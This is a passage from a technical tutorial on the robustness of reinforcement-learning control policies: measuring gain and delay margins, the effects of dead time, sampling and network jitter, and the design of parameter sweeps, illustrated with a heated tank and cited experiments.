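If the plant model is poor or missing, the engineer can find the gain margin by trial. A line of code multiplies the policy's action by a factor κ before it reaches the actuator, and the engineer looks for the value of κ at which a small disturbance no longer dies out. For the delay margin, the code passes the policy an old measurement instead of the current one. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe, 2019) finds the margins with a binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range, keeps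 the half that contains the edge of stability, and repeats. On the tank, a search for κ between 1 and 4 narrows the answer to within 0.1 in five tests.

These tests take longer as κ approaches the margin. At κ = 2.875, about 1.5 percent beyond the tank's true margin, the temperature swings take more than two hours to double. An engineer who watches for half an hour with a slightly noisy thermometer would probably call that loop stable. So the precision of a measured margin depends on the length of the trials as well as their number.

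In a process plant, the measured gain margin can depend on whether κ multiplies the whole action or only its departure from the resting value. A balancing robot needs no action at rest, so scaling the action doesn't move its resting point, but the tank needs 20 percent power to stay at 60 °C. If κ = 2 multiplies the whole action of the policy with slope 1.5, the tank comes to rest at 65.7 °C, where the network may have a different slope. Multiplying only the departure from 20 percent keeps the resting point at 60 °C, so the test measures the margin there. Scaling the whole action imitates a real fault, such as a stronger heating element, while scaling only the departure gives a result that can be compared with the calculated gain margin.

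Binary search also assumes that stability, once lost, does not return. Turchetta and colleagues make this assumption explicitly for delays, and it holds for the tank, whose loop gain only falls with frequency. It can fail on a plant with a resonance. Take a lightly damped mass on a spring that swings about once every six seconds, with a controller that pushes back at half the spring's stiffness:

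P(s) = 1 / (s² + 0.2s + 1), with a controller gain of 0.5

This loop is stable for delays up to 0.42 seconds and unstable between 0.42 and 3.9 seconds. It is stable again between 3.9 and 5.7 seconds because the late push arrives roughly in time with a later swing. A binary search between 0 and 8 seconds first tests 4 seconds, where the loop is stable, and so converges to 5.7 seconds, more than thirteen times the true margin. Increasing the delay from zero in small steps takes more trials but finds the first loss of stability, unless an unstable range is narrower than the step.

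### Two experiments with measured margins

Turchetta and colleagues used measured margins to choose controllers for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. They searched for controllers with both a high reward and a large margin, and compared this with a search for reward alone. For each approach, they trained five controllers in simulation and ran each one five times on the real pendulum. A run failed if the rod tilted more than 20 degrees.

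| Condition on the real pendulum | Reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% failed | 32% | 0% |
| Noise on motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise on angle readings | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 g added to the rod | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 25 runs of only five controllers, so one bad controller can lower it by 20 points. The difference between the first and last columns is still too large to attribute to chance. The controllers in the first column had done well in the simulator, but most could not balance the unmodified hardware for two seconds.

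This experiment uses the lower gain margin, which is how far the action can weaken before the rod falls. This suits a pendulum, which falls without control. It would be uninformative for the heated tank, which is stable with the heater fixed and therefore tolerates any weakening of the policy. The paper suggests that the gain margin worked better than the delay margin because it was less noisy to estimate.

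They counted a controller as stable if, in each of five separate five-second runs, the arm stayed within 8 degrees of its target and the rod within 4 degrees of vertical throughout the final second. A slowly growing oscillation can pass this test. They repeated the simulations of the best-looking controllers for longer and discarded some that the delay-margin search had selected, because these turned out to be unstable.

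The team also trained two controllers directly on the hardware, one for reward alone and one for both reward and gain margin. With 9 g added to the rod, the reward-only controller failed every time and the other never failed. With 5 g added and noise on the motor and sensors, neither failed, and the reward-only controller scored somewhat better.

All these controllers were linear. Each multiplied two angles and two angular speeds by four learned gains, so only the pendulum was nonlinear. The experiment is good evidence that measured margins predict survival on real hardware, but it did not test how well they predict it for a neural policy, whose slopes change with the state.

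Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, measured margins in a loop that did contain a neural network. They simulated a missile-like airframe with tail fins. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons read the angle of attack, Mach number and altitude, and set the four gains of a conventional autopilot. To find the gain margin, they inserted a factor before the fin actuator and raised it until the flight became unstable. For the phase margin they inserted a delay Δt instead, read the frequency f of the resulting oscillation from the plot, and used

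phase margin = 360·f·Δt

with f in cycles per second and Δt in seconds. The formula works because a pure delay adds lag without changing the loop gain, so the oscillation appears at the original crossover frequency. On the tank it gives 360 × 0.045 × 4.8, or about 77 degrees again, with f in cycles per minute. Shin and colleagues report a gain margin above a factor of two and a phase margin above 45 degrees at altitudes of 6, 8 and 10 km. The Mach number kept changing during these tests, so the results describe short stretches of flight rather than fixed operating points.

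The conventional autopilot probably made these good margins easier to reach. The network only adjusted the autopilot's gains, and engineers have used that autopilot structure on such airframes for decades. Another network, trained to command the fins directly, failed to follow commands that differed from those in training.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

A near-perfect reward does not guarantee that a policy has a reasonable margin. The control theorist John Doyle published a counterexample in 1978 from linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, in which the plant is linear, the cost is quadratic, and random noise affects both the plant and the sensors. The controller cannot see the full state, so the optimal controller estimates it from past measurements with a Kalman filter, which weighs a model's prediction against each new reading. The controller then applies a fixed gain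 to the estimate.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) uses a version of Doyle's plant sampled every 0.1 seconds. The plant is unstable, and the controller measures one of its two state variables. The cost weights the state a thousand times as heavily as the action, and the disturbances are far stronger than the sensor noise, so the optimal controller estimates and corrects very aggressively. The loop stays stable only for gain factors from 0.9802 to 1.0007, and its phase margin is 0.07 degrees. If the heated tank had an upper gain margin this small, it would become unstable if the heater delivered 2.0014 °C per percent instead of 2.

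Venkataraman and Seiler then applied reinforcement learning to the same plant. The policy had two internal memory variables and four adjustable parameters, and did not use the plant's equations. The training algorithm started from 30,000 random settings and improved each one with 100 gradient steps.

| Controller | Cost | Tolerated gain factors | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG controller | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
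| Learned policy | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° |

The learned policy came within about 8 percent of the lowest possible cost and had most of the optimal policy's fragility. It was linear, and its expected reward was computed exactly instead of being estimated from simulated runs, so sampling error doesn't explain the fragility. The policy is fragile because fragile policies earn higher reward on this plant. Better training would have brought it closer to the optimum, where the margins are even smaller.

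Training with stronger disturbances, the obvious remedy, shrinks the margins further on this plant because it encourages the policy to react more quickly to each reading. Venkataraman and Seiler explain that a disturbance enters the loop from outside, whereas a gain error is inside the loop and affects every correction. Increasing the penalty on the state also shrinks the margins.

Including gain errors in training restored the margin. Each training run multiplied the policy's action by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b. Twenty policies were trained at each value of b, up to 0.4. As b increased, the disk margin grew, but performance under normal conditions got worse. A designer can therefore use b to choose how much performance to give up for a larger margin.

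Repeating the experiment on a simplified flexible aircraft produced perhaps the clearest evidence that a policy's reward does not indicate its stability margin. Without random factors, 25 training runs gave policies with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but the gain increase they could tolerate, as given by their disk margins, ranged from 1.3 percent to 31 percent.

Recent work shows that plants like Doyle's are also hard to learn from data in the first place. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, consider a learner that receives N recorded runs of an unknown linear plant and has to produce a linear controller. For any learning algorithm, once N is large enough, the expected cost in excess of the optimum is at least

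Tr(H·F⁻¹) / (4N)

for some plant close to the one in question. H measures how steeply the cost rises when the designer has slightly wrong values for the plant's parameters, and F measures how much one recorded run reveals about those parameters. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. The bound is large when the cost is sensitive to exactly those parameters that the data leave uncertain.

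In a variant of Doyle's plant, the unknown parameter is the strength of the actuator, and a number σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on the action. As σ shrinks, the bound on excess cost after N runs grows in proportion to 1/(N·σ^1.5), while the cost of the optimal controller approaches a constant. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of runs needed for a given excess cost by 1,000. A better sensor makes the learning problem harder because the optimal controller reacts more aggressively to cleaner readings, which leaves the loop close to instability.

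The sensitivity H grows at the same rate even in a second variant from Lee and colleagues that is stable without control, as the heated tank is, although H is about 800 times smaller there. Giving the policy a longer history of measurements, a common practice with neural networks, does not help, because the bound covers every algorithm that produces a linear controller from the recorded data. Lee and colleagues call their Doyle-type example contrived and without an immediate application, but they expect similar sensitivity in plants that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. They cite high-purity distillation as a process where small modelling errors have long caused trouble.

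A controller that measures the full state can still have small margins. In continuous time, the optimal controller for a linear plant with a quadratic cost has good guaranteed margins if it measures every state variable. Lee and colleagues show that this guarantee disappears when the controller acts in discrete steps, as every neural policy does. On their version of Doyle's plant with full measurement, the controller tolerates a gain increase of less than 2√σ, or under 2 percent when σ is 0.0001.

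### How far from the operating point a margin holds

A calculated margin applies only to deviations small enough that the network's slopes do not change. The tank policy whose slope is 1.5 near the setpoint and 6 at deviations above 1 °C has a calculated gain margin of 2.8 at 60 °C. If the heater becomes 50 percent stronger, which is well inside the margin, small swings still die out, as the margin implies. But the largest swing that dies out shrinks from 3.2 to 1.7 °C, so a much smaller disturbance can upset the plant.

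A measured margin also depends on the size of the starting disturbance. On this tank, the margin is 2.8 when trials begin with 0.5 °C swings and about 1.3 when they begin with 2 °C swings. A measured margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the starting disturbance was.

*Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses the Jacobian only to analyze behavior near the target. It assumes that training produces a policy that brings the plant into a small ball around the target and whose slopes at the target are close to those of the best linear controller. The linearized loop then determines what happens inside the ball. Limiting the Jacobian to this role is appropriate, because margins computed at the target can't show whether the plant will reach the ball.

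Engineers have long handled locality by repeating the calculation at many operating points, as aircraft designers do across speeds and altitudes. Ren and Quan (2024), in *State-Compensation-Linearization-Based Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, warn that the resulting margins can be unreliable when the plant leaves those points and its nonlinearity is strong. They define margins that avoid both locality and the problem of returning stability. A loop has a delay margin of a given size only if its state decays to zero from every starting point and for every delay up to that size. They estimate these margins by sending sine waves of rising frequency through the loop. The method requires a special controller that separates the plant's linear part from the rest and cancels the nonlinearity, so it does not transfer to an ordinary neural policy. The nearest equivalent for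 networks is a proof that the disk margin holds for the whole network, including all its changes of slope. Junnarkar and colleagues build this proof into training.

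## Dead time, sampling rate and communication delay

The tank policy with a slope of 1.5 percent per degree has a delay margin of about 4.8 minutes, more than twice the dead time of 2 minutes. A slow analyser and a long interval between control updates can together add enough delay to use up this margin. A learned policy can also fail at delays well below its margin, because training usually uses one fixed timing and the policy comes to depend on it.

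### Where delay comes from

Some delay arises in the process itself, such as the tank's 2 minutes of dead time in the pipe, and this delay often grows at low flow. Measurement adds more. An analyser that takes 3 minutes to report a sample's composition adds 3 minutes of pure delay. A filter that smooths a noisy signal responds at once but takes time to catch up, so it delays slow changes and weakens fast ones. The controller also needs time to compute. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a robot arm, images took about 30 ms to reach the computer, processing took 5 ms and the policy took another 5 ms.

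If the policy runs on a remote computer, the network adds a delay that varies from message to message. This variation is called jitter. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) measured the round-trip time between a desktop computer running a policy and a small Raspberry Pi computer running a simulated plant. Over ordinary Wi-Fi the median was 34.5 ms, but one message in twenty took more than 68 ms. When the network loses a message, the controller usually keeps the last value, which is one control period older than it should be. Losing one message in ten at random adds only about a ninth of a control period to the average delay, but roughly one update in a thousand follows three losses in a row.

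When the delays are fixed and the loop is linear, only their total around the loop matters for stability. Two minutes of delay in the pipe plus two in the analyser have the same effect as four in the pipe. A delay in passing on a new setpoint doesn't affect stability, because it lies outside the loop. Jitter is harder to deal with, because a loop that is stable at every fixed delay in a range can still be unstable when the delay varies within that range.

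### Spending the tank's delay margin

A pure delay of τ multiplies the loop's transfer function by e^(−iωτ). This factor has size one, so the crossover frequency ω_c stays where it is, and the lag there grows by ω_c·τ radians. The loop reaches the edge of stability when this extra lag equals the phase margin φ, so

delay margin = φ / ω_c

with φ in radians. For the tank this is 1.35 / 0.283, or about 4.8 minutes. A loop with several crossover frequencies needs the calculation at each one, and the smallest result counts.

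The formula also shows that phase margin alone doesn't determine how much delay a loop can tolerate, because crossover frequency matters too. The gentle PI settings have a phase margin of only 56 degrees, against 77 for the policy, but their crossover is slower, so their delay margin of 4.7 minutes is almost the same as the policy's. The Ziegler–Nichols settings have a phase margin of 31 degrees and a crossover more than twice as fast as that of the gentle settings, so their delay margin is only 1.2 minutes.

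Sampling uses up some of the margin too. A policy that updates every T minutes holds each action for T minutes, so the reading behind the current action is on average T/2 old. In frequency terms, holding a signal multiplies it by

(1 − e^(−iωT)) / (iωT)

which has a lag of exactly ωT/2, the same as a delay of T/2. This half-sample rule makes it easy to draw up a budget for the tank:

| Change to the loop | Delay added | Margin left |
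|---|---|---|
| Continuous policy | none | 4.8 min |
| Updates every minute | 0.5 min | 4.3 min |
| Updates every 5 minutes instead | 2 min more | 2.3 min |
| Analyser that reports 3 minutes late | 3 min more | −0.7 min |

The last line means that the loop is unstable. An exact calculation for the sampled loop also shows instability, with temperature swings that repeat every 24 minutes, each about 1.5 times as large as the one before. With five-minute updates, the exact limit on analyser delay is 2.4 minutes, close to the rule's 2.3. They differ because holding an action also reduces the loop gain slightly. A filter with a 3-minute time constant would do less harm than the analyser, again because it weakens the signal as well as delaying it. It would leave about 1.6 minutes.

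If the computed action is not applied to the heater until the next update, it adds a full period of delay to the existing half period. This extra delay is easy to overlook in a simulator, where the action normally takes effect as soon as the policy returns it.

If the loop gain stays below one at every frequency, no fixed delay can destabilize the loop, because there is no crossover. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) gives a version of this condition for neural policies that act on the current state and whose slope has a known upper bound. For the tank, the condition requires a slope below 0.5 percent per degree everywhere. Such a policy is weak, because even at that limit it would cancel only half the effect of a lasting disturbance.

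### Why learned policies are more exposed

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the policy sees the full state. A late reading breaks this assumption. Suppose the thermometer shows 61 °C. If the policy cut the power a minute ago, cooler liquid is already on its way and the policy should wait. If it raised the power a minute ago, it should cut the power now. A policy that sees only the temperature cannot tell these cases apart. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys the field and treats this loss of information as its central problem.

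Changing the time step causes a separate problem. The network is trained at one time step and never receives it as an input, so what it learns about rates of change or cumulative effects holds only for that step. Suppose a network outputs changes in heater power and has learned to imitate the gentle PI controller at one-minute updates. For each degree of error, it adds 0.14 percent of power per update. If a faster computer lets it update every 12 seconds, it adds 0.14 percent five times a minute. This is the same as raising ki from 0.14 to 0.7, and the tank starts to oscillate with growing swings, even though faster updates reduce the delay. The formula for an ordinary PI controller includes the update period, so the software corrects for the change.

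Robot policies can also fail when they run at a slower rate than the one they were trained at. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests policies that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. At the training rate of 20 updates a second, the arm completes only about 17 percent of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the policies learn to command nearly the largest movement allowed. At 5 updates a second, the arm completes about 64 percent of each commanded movement, so it overshoots. The slower rate reduced the policies' pooled success by 78 percent. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, fell to 9.9 percent of its normal success rate. Giving it four times as long raised this only to 20.6 percent, while keeping the interval between observations fixed raised it to 80.3 percent, so lack of time was not the main cause.

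More frequent control updates may bring no benefit. In Q-learning, a common training method, the network estimates the long-run value of taking each action for one step. As the step gets shorter, a single action matters less, and the differences between actions become hard to learn. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) compares this method with one that learns rates of change in continuous time, on a balancing task that involves keeping an angle within bounds. At the rate used to collect the data, neither policy maintained balance. With updates every 0.02 seconds, the continuous-time policy lasted the full 10 seconds in every trial, but the Q-learning policy still failed after about 1.3 seconds. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) reports a similar contrast over 30 training runs, with the conventional policy doing best at exactly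 its training interval.

Some policies are less sensitive. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that the time step used at test had only limited effects on performance. An engineer therefore has to measure each policy's sensitivity.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to shorten the delay. When Purves and Liò moved a pole-balancing policy from the desktop to the small computer beside the simulated plant, the median latency fell from 38 to 6 ms and the average score rose from 448 to 472 out of 500. This is possible only if the policy is small enough to run on the local hardware.

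**Past actions in the input.** If the delay is fixed and known, giving the network the latest reading and every action taken since then restores the missing information. For the tank, that means two past heater outputs at one-minute updates and ten at 12-second updates. Alves Neto recommends this for short, fixed delays and warns that long histories slow down learning. A history also makes the network more dependent on the update interval used in training, since two outputs cover ten minutes if updates come every five minutes.

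A recurrent network can use its internal memory instead of a fixed list of past values and learn how far back to look. According to Alves Neto, these networks are harder to train, need more memory and computing power, and are sensitive to the length of the training sequences.

**Predictors.** A predictor estimates the present state from old data. The oldest kind, the Smith predictor of 1957, runs two copies of a plant model, one with the dead time and one without. The policy receives the measurement minus the delayed copy's output plus the undelayed copy's. If the model is exact, the policy in effect controls a plant with no dead time. A designer can then train the policy with no dead time in the loop and add the predictor afterwards, as Wafi did.

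On the tank, this would stabilize even the slope of 6 percent per degree that causes growing oscillations at 75 °C. The weakness is an error in the assumed dead time. For a linearized policy on a stable plant with an otherwise exact model, Wafi proves that the loop remains stable if

|actual delay − assumed delay| · max |s·Φ(s)| < 1

where Φ is the closed-loop response without dead time and the maximum runs over all frequencies. With a slope of 1.5 this guarantees stability for errors up to 3.3 minutes. With a slope of 6 the guarantee shrinks to 0.83 minutes. The condition is cautious, and the exact limit for a dead time longer than assumed is about 3.4 minutes in the second case. But a designer who uses the predictor to justify a more aggressive policy gives up much of the tolerance. On plants that are unstable without control, a Smith predictor can also conceal a growing internal mode behind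 a good-looking output, so short successful runs prove little.

A learned predictor can handle delays that vary. Deng and Yang (2026), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays*, made one robot arm follow another over a simulated network. A recurrent network estimated where the leading arm was now, and a learned policy added small corrections to a conventional controller. They compared this with an earlier method that predicts only when a new message arrives, and with a conventional controller that uses the old data directly. The mean tracking errors in simulation were:

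| Total delay | Recurrent predictor | Earlier predictor | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–210 ms | 0.036 m | 0.099 m | 0.24 m |
| 250–290 ms | 0.050 m | 0.119 m | 0.618 m |
| 90–290 ms | 0.037 m | 0.100 m | 0.671 m |

The first and last rows have the same average delay, 190 ms, so the difference between them is due to jitter. Jitter nearly tripled the error without prediction but hardly affected either predictor. On a real arm, the recurrent version had a mean error of 0.045 m under the strongest jitter. The varying delay in this experiment affected the leader's movements, which act as a moving setpoint. The delay inside the follower's loop was constant, so the results concern tracking more than stability margins. Training took 500,000 updates for the predictor and three million simulated steps for the policy.

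**Randomized delays.** The training program can draw a new delay for each episode or message, so that the policy learns to handle a range of delays. Purves and Liò tested this on the pole-balancing task with ten training runs per method. Their degraded Wi-Fi had an average latency of 80 ms, jitter of 40 ms and 10 percent loss.

| Training | Score without a network | Score on degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|
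| No delay | 495 | 92 |
| Fixed 50 ms delay | 482 | 218 |
| Varying delay and losses | 476 | 378 |

The drawbacks were a slightly lower score under perfect conditions and about half the training speed. Purves and Liò conclude that jitter and loss do more damage than constant latency, but the evidence for this is weaker. They trained further policies on one effect at a time and tested them all on the same degraded network, where those trained on latency scored 275, those trained on jitter 315 and those trained on loss 308. This test compares the benefits of training on each effect and doesn't isolate the damage each one does. The 275 and the 218 in the table also both come from training with a constant 50 ms delay, yet they differ by more than the latency and jitter scores do. The policies trained without delay dropped to 288 even over a cable with a median latency under 9 ms, which suggests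 that something besides network latency contributed.

A changed control period needs a different remedy. *ODE Policy* (2026) describes a robot policy that outputs a direction of motion in continuous time, from which the software can compute actions at any rate. After training at 20 Hz, the policy succeeded in 94.8 percent of trials at that rate, 93.3 percent at 40 Hz and 92.5 percent at 80 Hz.

### Sweeping delay and control period

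The engineer first sets a criterion for passing the test. For the tank, it might be that after a 6 °C drop in feed temperature, each temperature swing must be smaller than the last and the temperature must settle within two hours. Starting from normal operation, the engineer then changes the dead time, sampling rate or communication delay in small steps, one at a time, and records the first value at which the controller fails the criterion. The report should state the size of the disturbance and the length of the run, because both can change the result.

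Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, provide software for the three sweeps that matter most:

- **Observation delay.** The program stores readings with their times and gives the policy an old one. It interpolates between stored readings, so the delay can be a fraction of a control period.
- **Action delay.** A buffer holds each command for a whole number of periods. At the start of a run the buffer needs sensible contents. For the tank this means 20 percent power, since a buffer full of zeros would cool the liquid and look like a disturbance.
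- **Control period.** The program holds each action for longer or shorter than in training, while the plant runs at its normal speed.

In a linear loop, the first two sweeps give the same stability limit. The limits can differ for a policy that reads its own past actions, because with an action delay the plant has not yet received some of the commands in the policy's input.

The period sweep shows how a policy's behaviour depends on the step length. For example, two of the earlier tank policies are normally updated once a minute. The first responds only to the current temperature, with a slope of 1.5. The second has slopes of −4.5 on the current temperature and +3 on the previous one, so it also responds to the change between readings.

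| Policy | Extra delay at which it fails | Control period at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current temperature only | 4.2 min | 9.8 min |
| Current and previous temperature | 3.2 min | 1.5 min |

The half-sample rule predicts that the second policy will work with sampling periods of up to about 7 minutes. It fails at 1.5 minutes because the temperature changes more between readings when they are further apart, and the policy responds as if the temperature were changing faster. A policy that fails at a much shorter period than the rule predicts probably has the same fault.

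After the separate sweeps, the tester combines conditions, starting with a longer sampling period and a late analyser, then adding random communication delays and losses. The average delay doesn't fully describe these random conditions, so the report should also include the 95th-percentile delay and the loss rate. Random delays also require repeated runs, because a single run may not include a damaging sequence.

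### Measured limits

Wafi's simulations come closest to this procedure for a process plant. The plant is driven by a sticking valve and has a gain of 3.8 and a time constant of 156 seconds. Wafi tested a policy trained without delay at dead times of 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 300 seconds. It worked below about 20 seconds, an eighth of the time constant, and got worse beyond that. The limit is approximate because no dead times between 10 and 25 seconds were tested. The tank policy's delay margin is nearly half the tank's time constant. The training reward may explain part of the difference. It gave ten points per step for an error within 0.1 and much less for larger errors, with no penalty for moving the valve, which favors aggressive control. The conventional controllers in the same study also got worse with longer dead times, and they diverged at 300 seconds.

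Yin and colleagues tested an arm policy on hardware at ten actions per second. It worked smoothly at a total latency of about 40 ms, although its training had not included randomized latency. When they raised the computing time from 5 to 60 ms, the arm jittered and performance dropped substantially. If the other delays stayed the same, the total latency rose to about 95 ms. Holding each action for a tenth of a second adds another 50 ms on average in both cases, so the effective delay rose from roughly 90 to 145 ms. The longest delay the policy can tolerate lies somewhere between these two values.

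Some simulated robots fail at much shorter delays. Chen and colleagues delayed the actions of a one-legged hopping robot by one or two control periods (8 or 16 ms). The strongest methods in their comparison lost about two-thirds of their score, because a late correction makes the robot fall. Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, the one that coped best with latency had trained with random changes in gravity, body dimensions and motor strength, but without random delays.

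They also tested a simulated humanoid that updates 50 times a second, with actions arriving 20 to 80 ms late. The two policies with the highest performance scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of these runs. Those scores came from five other difficult conditions, only one of which was a fixed 80 ms delay, so a policy could score highly and still handle delay badly. Delays of this size also occur on real hardware. A two-armed robot running at 60 Hz had a logged execution delay of 83 ms, or five control periods.

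## Sensitivity to model error: parameter sweeps and domain randomization

A plant can differ from the simulator in ways other than delay. With parametric error, the simulator has the right equations but a wrong number in them, such as a heat-transfer coefficient that is 20 percent too high because the real surface has fouled. If the simulator lacks an equation altogether, it has missing dynamics. This can happen because its author assumed that a valve opens instantly when the real one takes several seconds. A parameter sweep, which runs the closed loop many times with different values of the simulator's parameters, can show how sensitive a policy is to parametric error but not to missing dynamics.

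### Why a sweep cannot find a missing lag

Suppose the heated tank's simulator omits the dead time. The model is then K/(1 + Ts), where K is the heater gain and T the time constant. A policy that acts continuously with a slope of 6 percent per degree is stable on this model for every positive K and T, so the engineer could vary both by a factor of a hundred without seeing a failure. On the real tank, which has 2 minutes of dead time, the same policy causes growing oscillations.

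The sweep misses this because the model's response never lags by more than 90 degrees, whatever the values of K and T, and an oscillation needs a lag of 180 degrees to sustain itself. Changing K and T shifts the frequencies at which the lag builds up, but only a new term, such as a dead time or a valve lag, can take the lag beyond 90 degrees.

The engineer can include missing dynamics in a sweep by giving them parameters. For example, the simulator could include a valve lag, a sensor lag and an extra dead time, all normally zero, and the sweep could increase them. This covers only effects that someone thought to add. The disk margin does not require listing these effects in advance, but it applies only near one operating point.

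### What a neglected lag costs

Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of a neglected lag on a simulated motor that turns a shaft to a given angle:

G(s) = 1 / (s(1 + s)(1 + τs))

The main time constant is one unit of time, and τ is the extra lag. The controller updates every 0.1 units and receives only the angle and the speed, not the state that the lag adds. The experiment compared two ways of learning the controller. The model-free learner used recorded data to estimate the long-run cost of each action, improved the controller, and repeated the process. The model-based learner fitted a second-order model to data and calculated the best controller for that model.

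Both had to meet the same stability requirements, which guarantee a gain margin of at least 2.4 and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees. For each value of τ, Svedlund and colleagues lowered the penalty on control action, which makes the controller faster, until the loop reached one of the limits. They then recorded the rise time, the time the angle takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of a step.

| Neglected lag τ | Rise time, model-free | Rise time, model-based |
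|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

A lag of 0.1 is a tenth of the motor's main time constant, small enough that many engineers would leave it out of a simulator. It made the model-based controller 5 times slower and the model-free one almost 250 times slower. Even a lag of 0.01 made the model-free controller 13 times slower.

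These controllers were linear-quadratic learners rather than neural networks, and each was a set of fixed gains on two measurements. The paper also includes two trained deep reinforcement learning algorithms, but compares them only on driving an electric car efficiently. The size of the effect on a neural policy is therefore unknown.

Filtering removes much of the problem. Svedlund and Lennartson (2025), in *Robust Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning*, passed the measured states and the control signal through low-pass filters, which weaken the fast signals that a short lag affects most. With the filters, the two methods were about equally sensitive to neglected dynamics. They still recommend the model-based method, partly because an engineer can check the fitted model with a step response before using it.

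### Sweep designs for eight parameters

A reactor model might have eight uncertain parameters, each with a lowest and a highest plausible value. These ranges form an eight-dimensional box, in which each point represents a possible plant. One run simulates a standard disturbance on one of these plants.

| Design | Runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time, low and high | 17 | Combinations |
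| Derivatives at the nominal plant | 9 | Effects that appear only with larger changes |
| All corners of the box | 256 | Failures inside the box |
| 16 selected corners | 16 | Failures that need four or more extreme values |
| Grid with three values each | 6,561 | Failures between grid points |
| Random or Latin hypercube samples | Often 100 to 1,000 | Small failing regions, especially near corners |
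| Search for the worst plant | Often several hundred | Failing regions the search never approaches |

If the simulation includes random noise, each run needs repeating, which multiplies these counts.

Varying one parameter at a time gives results that are easy to interpret but can be badly misleading. The tank policy with a slope of 1.5 percent per degree remains stable if either the heater gain or the dead time doubles. If both double, the loop gain is 6, which exceeds the stability limit of 4.6 at a dead time of 4 minutes. The temperature swings then repeat about every 13 minutes, each almost twice as large as the last.

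**Corners.** Testing every corner would find this failure, and so would a standard selection of 16 corners in which any three parameters appear in all eight of their high and low combinations. But corner tests can miss failures that occur between the extremes. The spring-mounted mass discussed earlier is stable with no extra delay and with 5 seconds of delay, but unstable with 2 seconds.

The number of random samples needed depends on how small a failing region the engineer wants to find, not on the number of parameters. Random sampling is good at finding failures that involve two parameters, because two given parameters both fall in the top fifth of their ranges about once in 25 samples. All eight parameters do so only about once in 390,000 samples. A Latin hypercube of 100 runs divides each parameter's range into 100 slices and uses each slice once. This spreads the samples evenly over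 each range but doesn't guarantee that any particular combination occurs.

Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, used random samples to check a quadcopter model rather than a controller. They ran 4,096 simulations with the motor commands from a real flight, varying the inertia, thrust and torque by up to 2 percent and the centre of gravity by up to 2 mm. The model captured the real motion for about 200 ms and then drifted increasingly far from it. Errors in the centre of gravity had a particularly large influence, so a sweep of a policy for this vehicle should include the centre of gravity, even though it is easy to treat as known.

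The engineer can estimate the derivative of the response with respect to each parameter by changing that parameter slightly and recording how much the response changes. For eight parameters, this takes one nominal run and eight runs with small changes. Automatic differentiation can get the same information from a single run. Ranking the parameters by their derivatives helps in choosing ranges for a larger sweep. But derivatives describe only the effects of small changes, so they can't show how far a parameter can move before the loop becomes unstable.

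**Worst-case search.** An optimizer looks for the plant on which the policy does worst. A simple version tries each parameter slightly higher and lower, moves to the worst plant it finds, and repeats. Each round takes 16 runs, so 20 rounds take 320. The search needs a graded score, such as the ratio of one temperature swing to the next, because a pass or fail result doesn't show which direction is worse. If the search finds a realistic plant that is unstable under the policy, the policy is not robust to model error. If it finds none, one may still exist, because the search may have stopped at a local worst case. Only the certificates that allow for uncertainty, discussed later, can rule out a failure anywhere in the box.

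A search can also find combinations of parameters that no real plant could have. Halving the flow through the heated tank roughly doubles its heater gain, dead time and time constant. The loop stays stable because the longer time constant compensates for the higher gain. Varying these three parameters independently would produce a failure that no change in flow could cause. It is better to vary the physical cause, here the flow, and let the simulator calculate its effects.

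For eight parameters, a reasonable sequence is to test the 16 corners, then a few hundred random samples, and then start searches from the worst plants found so far. This takes about a thousand runs, which is practical for most process simulators.

### Parameter sensitivities of a real pendulum

An engineer needs to measure sensitivities with the policy running, because feedback can make a plant much more or much less sensitive. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine learning textbook, contains an extreme example from 2021. The plant only stores its last two inputs, so without control it is about as stable as a plant can be. If the cost function penalizes any difference between the two stored values, the best controller repeats the last input. An actuator that is 1 percent stronger than expected then makes each input 1 percent larger than the one before, and the signal grows without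 limit.

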